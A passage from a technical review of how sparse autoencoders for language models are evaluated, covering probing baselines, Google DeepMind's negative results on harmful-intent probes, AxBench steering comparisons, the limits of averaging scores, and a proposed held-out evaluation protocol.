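The KL-only SAE of Braun and colleagues would probably pass the sufficiency test and do badly on necessity. In the earlier example, the activation was $(3, 4)$ and the reconstruction was $(0.6, 0.8)$. The next layer rescales both to the same vector. The SAE missed $(2.4, 3.2)$, which points in the same direction, so if we ignore the average term, the next layer receives the same input whether the evaluator keeps the reconstruction or removes it. No known study has run the necessity test on such an SAE.

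Reconstruction error at later layers revealed the problem with the KL-only SAE, but only because that error wasn't in the training loss. Evaluations also need to include path tests, because a lookup table would pass every test of individual latents.

### Probing against ordinary classifiers

Comparing dictionaries with each other can't show whether any of them is useful. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that SAEs should improve performance on a real task that is hard to fake. They chose probing, using 113 yes-or-no tasks such as predicting whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page.

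The ordinary probes used five methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks, on activations from Gemma-2-9B. The SAE probes were sparse, using 16 or 128 latents.

The researchers then tested how much adding SAE probes to existing tools would help. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, once with only the ordinary methods and once with SAE probes included. They point out that picking the best of many SAEs by test score could have made SAEs look better than they were.

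With plenty of data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no overall benefit when training examples were few, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the inputs changed. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on French translations of the same prompts (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing).

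The result depended heavily on the strength of the baseline. When SAE probes and ordinary probes both read only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. Letting SAE probes use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text raised this to 19.6%. Giving the ordinary probes a good way to combine tokens as well lowered it to 8.7%.

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE architectures published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer architectures had slightly higher probing scores, but the trend was not statistically significant. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), Kantamneni and Engels contrast this with reconstruction and cross-entropy at a given sparsity, which did improve over the same period. This is the best available evidence on tuning by the field as a whole. More than a year of progress on these proxy metrics had little measurable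 effect on a separate task, though the probing scores varied enough to hide a small real gain.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) describe a similar test at Google DeepMind. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in user prompts, then tested them on prompts from other datasets with new jailbreaks. They expected a probe on a few SAE latents to ignore superficial cues and generalise better than an ordinary linear probe.

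The linear probe was nearly perfect on the new prompts, with an AUC of about 0.999. Probes on about 20 latents also did very well on prompts like those in training, but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Another experiment showed that the SAEs had lost relevant information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation had an AUC 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on the new ones. Testing only on familiar prompts would have missed nearly all of this drop.

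Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. The team had used SAE latents to discover that only the harmless prompts contained questions. It removed cues like this before training the probes, which probably helped the linear probe too. Partly because of these results, the team lowered the priority of SAE research. It recommended that future work focus much less on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

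Other researchers questioned what the test measures. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks replied that even a perfect SAE might not make sparse probes generalise much better. He prefers tasks in which a person uses her understanding of the latents, such as stopping a profession classifier from relying on gender without using gender labels. But he notes that deleting gendered words from the text also works well on that task. Another commenter pointed out that the model's concept of harmful intent may differ slightly from the benchmark's, and suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse.

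A member of the DeepMind team answered that probing was only one of several reasons for the decision, and that SAEs should be useful on tasks people care about. Losing to a linear probe weakens the practical case for using a dictionary, but it doesn't prove that the dictionary describes the model wrongly.

### AxBench and the choice of labels

Researchers have had a similar dispute about steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other ways of making a model write about a concept. It took 500 concepts from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The supervised methods learned from 144 examples per concept, which cost less than a cent to generate.

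AxBench scores steered text the same way as the steering test of Wang and colleagues. Prompting the model to include the concept worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. For detecting concepts, one of the best methods was the difference between the average activations of positive and negative examples. SAEs were not competitive on either task.

AxBench relies on existing descriptions to match latents to concepts, so a wrong description counts against the SAE. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced these descriptions with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users add to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They looked for latents that fired often in posts with a given tag and seldom in others. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches.

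For several sites, these latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA (fine-tuning with low-rank adapters) had in AxBench. They were still worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their settings by hand on one layer and seven sites, and held out another layer and four other sites. Steering generally improved on AxBench's SAE results at both layers, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

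The comparison with LoRA is less reliable, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts while the SAE score comes from the tags that best matched the SAE's latents. Prompting also scored higher on the new tags, possibly because they are simpler. Running LoRA on the same tags would settle the comparison.

Removing the check on latents' effect on the output made only a modest difference, so latents chosen by their firing alone could steer well. This is more encouraging for firing-based scores than the results of Tan and colleagues. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge gave a concept score of 0 to some texts that matched the label. Heavy tuning to AxBench could exploit this flaw.

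A steering score therefore depends on the dictionary, the labels and the rule for choosing latents. Comparing dictionaries with AxBench requires using the same labelling method for all of them.

### Whether combining scores helps

Averaging several scores reduces the errors that are specific to each one, but not an error they share. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality $G$, a shared flaw $B$ and its own error $e_i$, all independent and normal. If a developer selects on the average of $k$ such scores, the share of the gain that is real is

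$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(B) + \mathrm{Var}(e)/k}$$

With equal variances, the real share is 33% for one score and 45% for five, and it never exceeds 50%, however many scores are used. If each of the five scores had its own independent flaw instead of a shared one, the real share would be 71%.

Smith and colleagues describe an artificial SAE in which most latents each detect one pair of adjacent words, and a small remainder reconstructs the whole activation. Suppose 60,000 word-pair latents have an autointerp score of 0.95, and the other 5,000 score 0.50 and fire on half of all tokens. The average score is 0.92 and the reconstruction is perfect. A second autointerp judge would probably give similar scores, but measuring L0 would expose the problem, because about 2,500 latents are active on every token.

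Smith and colleagues also recommend weighting each latent's autointerp score by how often it fires, which brings the average in this example down to 0.50. When they trained SAEs with a penalty on frequent latents, the weighted score stayed about the same or improved. A commenter objected that the penalty might split directions the model uses often into rarer latents that only look more interpretable. The researchers agreed this was plausible. Frequency weighting fixes one flaw in autointerp, but it wouldn't reveal this kind of splitting.

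An average can also hide a weak component. In the benchmark of Tan and colleagues, Kimi K3 scored 77% as high as the experts overall, but only 52% as high on steering. Requiring a minimum on each score avoids this, although with many scores a good dictionary will sometimes fall below one of the minimums by chance.

Useful tests also tend to become targets. Kantamneni and colleagues' probing datasets are now part of SAEBench as sae-probes, and Chanin wants benchmarks that the field can reliably optimise. Kantamneni and Engels would like SAEs to be trained for good downstream performance, and note that the company Goodfire has already prioritised steering in its releases. These are sensible ways to improve SAEs, but evaluators will need new tests to check the results, and should keep some of them unpublished.

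### A protocol for an SAE trained on output loss

Suppose a developer trains an SAE on MSE and output loss together and claims that its latents describe the model better than those of an ordinary SAE. Lower output loss can't support this claim, because it was the training target. An evaluator could test the claim with three comparison SAEs:

- an ordinary SAE with the same architecture, width and training data in the same order, trained on MSE alone;
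- the same ordinary SAE followed by a small linear correction fitted to output loss, which leaves every latent's firing unchanged;
- a null SAE trained on the developer's loss, with its directions held close to random starting values.

The developer tunes the learning rate, the weight on output loss and the sparsity settings on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. She may look only at MSE, output loss and L0. The ordinary SAE gets the same number of tuning runs, because Kantamneni and colleagues argue that baselines deserve equal effort. She then fixes all the settings, and the evaluator trains the final SAEs on a different layer.

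The held-out scores, which nobody computes during tuning, are RAVEL, absorption and reconstruction error at later layers. Earlier SAEs trained on output loss did worse on these scores, so these are the most likely to reveal damage. Autointerp would be a weaker choice because it ignores the decoder.

The evaluator trains each design from five seeds at L0 values of 40, 80 and 160, and averages each score over the three levels. The ordinary SAEs come first. The standard deviation $s$ of their averages across seeds sets the smallest difference that will count:

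$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.0083,\,4}\; s\,\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{5}} \approx 2.5\,s$$

The factor $t$ is 3.96 here because three scores share a total false alarm rate of 5%. If $s$ is 0.008 on RAVEL, two designs' scores must differ by more than 0.020. The formula assumes that both designs' scores vary equally between seeds.

The evaluator also measures how closely the five dictionaries at each L0 match each other, and sets a limit in advance on how far their agreement may fall below that of the ordinary dictionaries. A limit of 0.05 in average cosine similarity would be reasonable.

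Any of these results would count against the developer's claim:

- RAVEL, absorption or reconstruction at later layers is worse than for the ordinary SAE by more than the threshold.
- The dictionaries from different seeds agree less than the allowance permits.
- The ordinary SAE with the linear correction does about as well on output loss and the held-out scores, which would mean that the gain didn't require new latents.
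- The null SAE comes within the threshold on the held-out scores, which would mean that those scores can't show the latents are better.

If output loss improves and no held-out score changes by more than its threshold, the developer has a better substitute for the layer but no evidence of better concepts. She also hasn't shown that the new training is harmless. If RAVEL rises by 0.006 and its threshold is 0.020, the true difference could be anywhere from a fall of 0.014 to a rise of 0.026. Ten seeds per design would lower the threshold to about 0.010.

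To show that the SAE is also useful in practice, an evaluator needs to compare it with methods that don't use a dictionary. For probing, she would check whether adding the SAE to a set of well-tuned ordinary probes improves their test scores, including on inputs unlike the training data. For steering, she would compare it with prompting, LoRA and difference-in-means on the same concepts, and measure how much each method harms the model's other abilities.

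The last step is a single run on a second language model, with no further changes to the method. If the developer revises her SAE after seeing the results, these scores are no longer held out for the new version, and the evaluator has to choose others.
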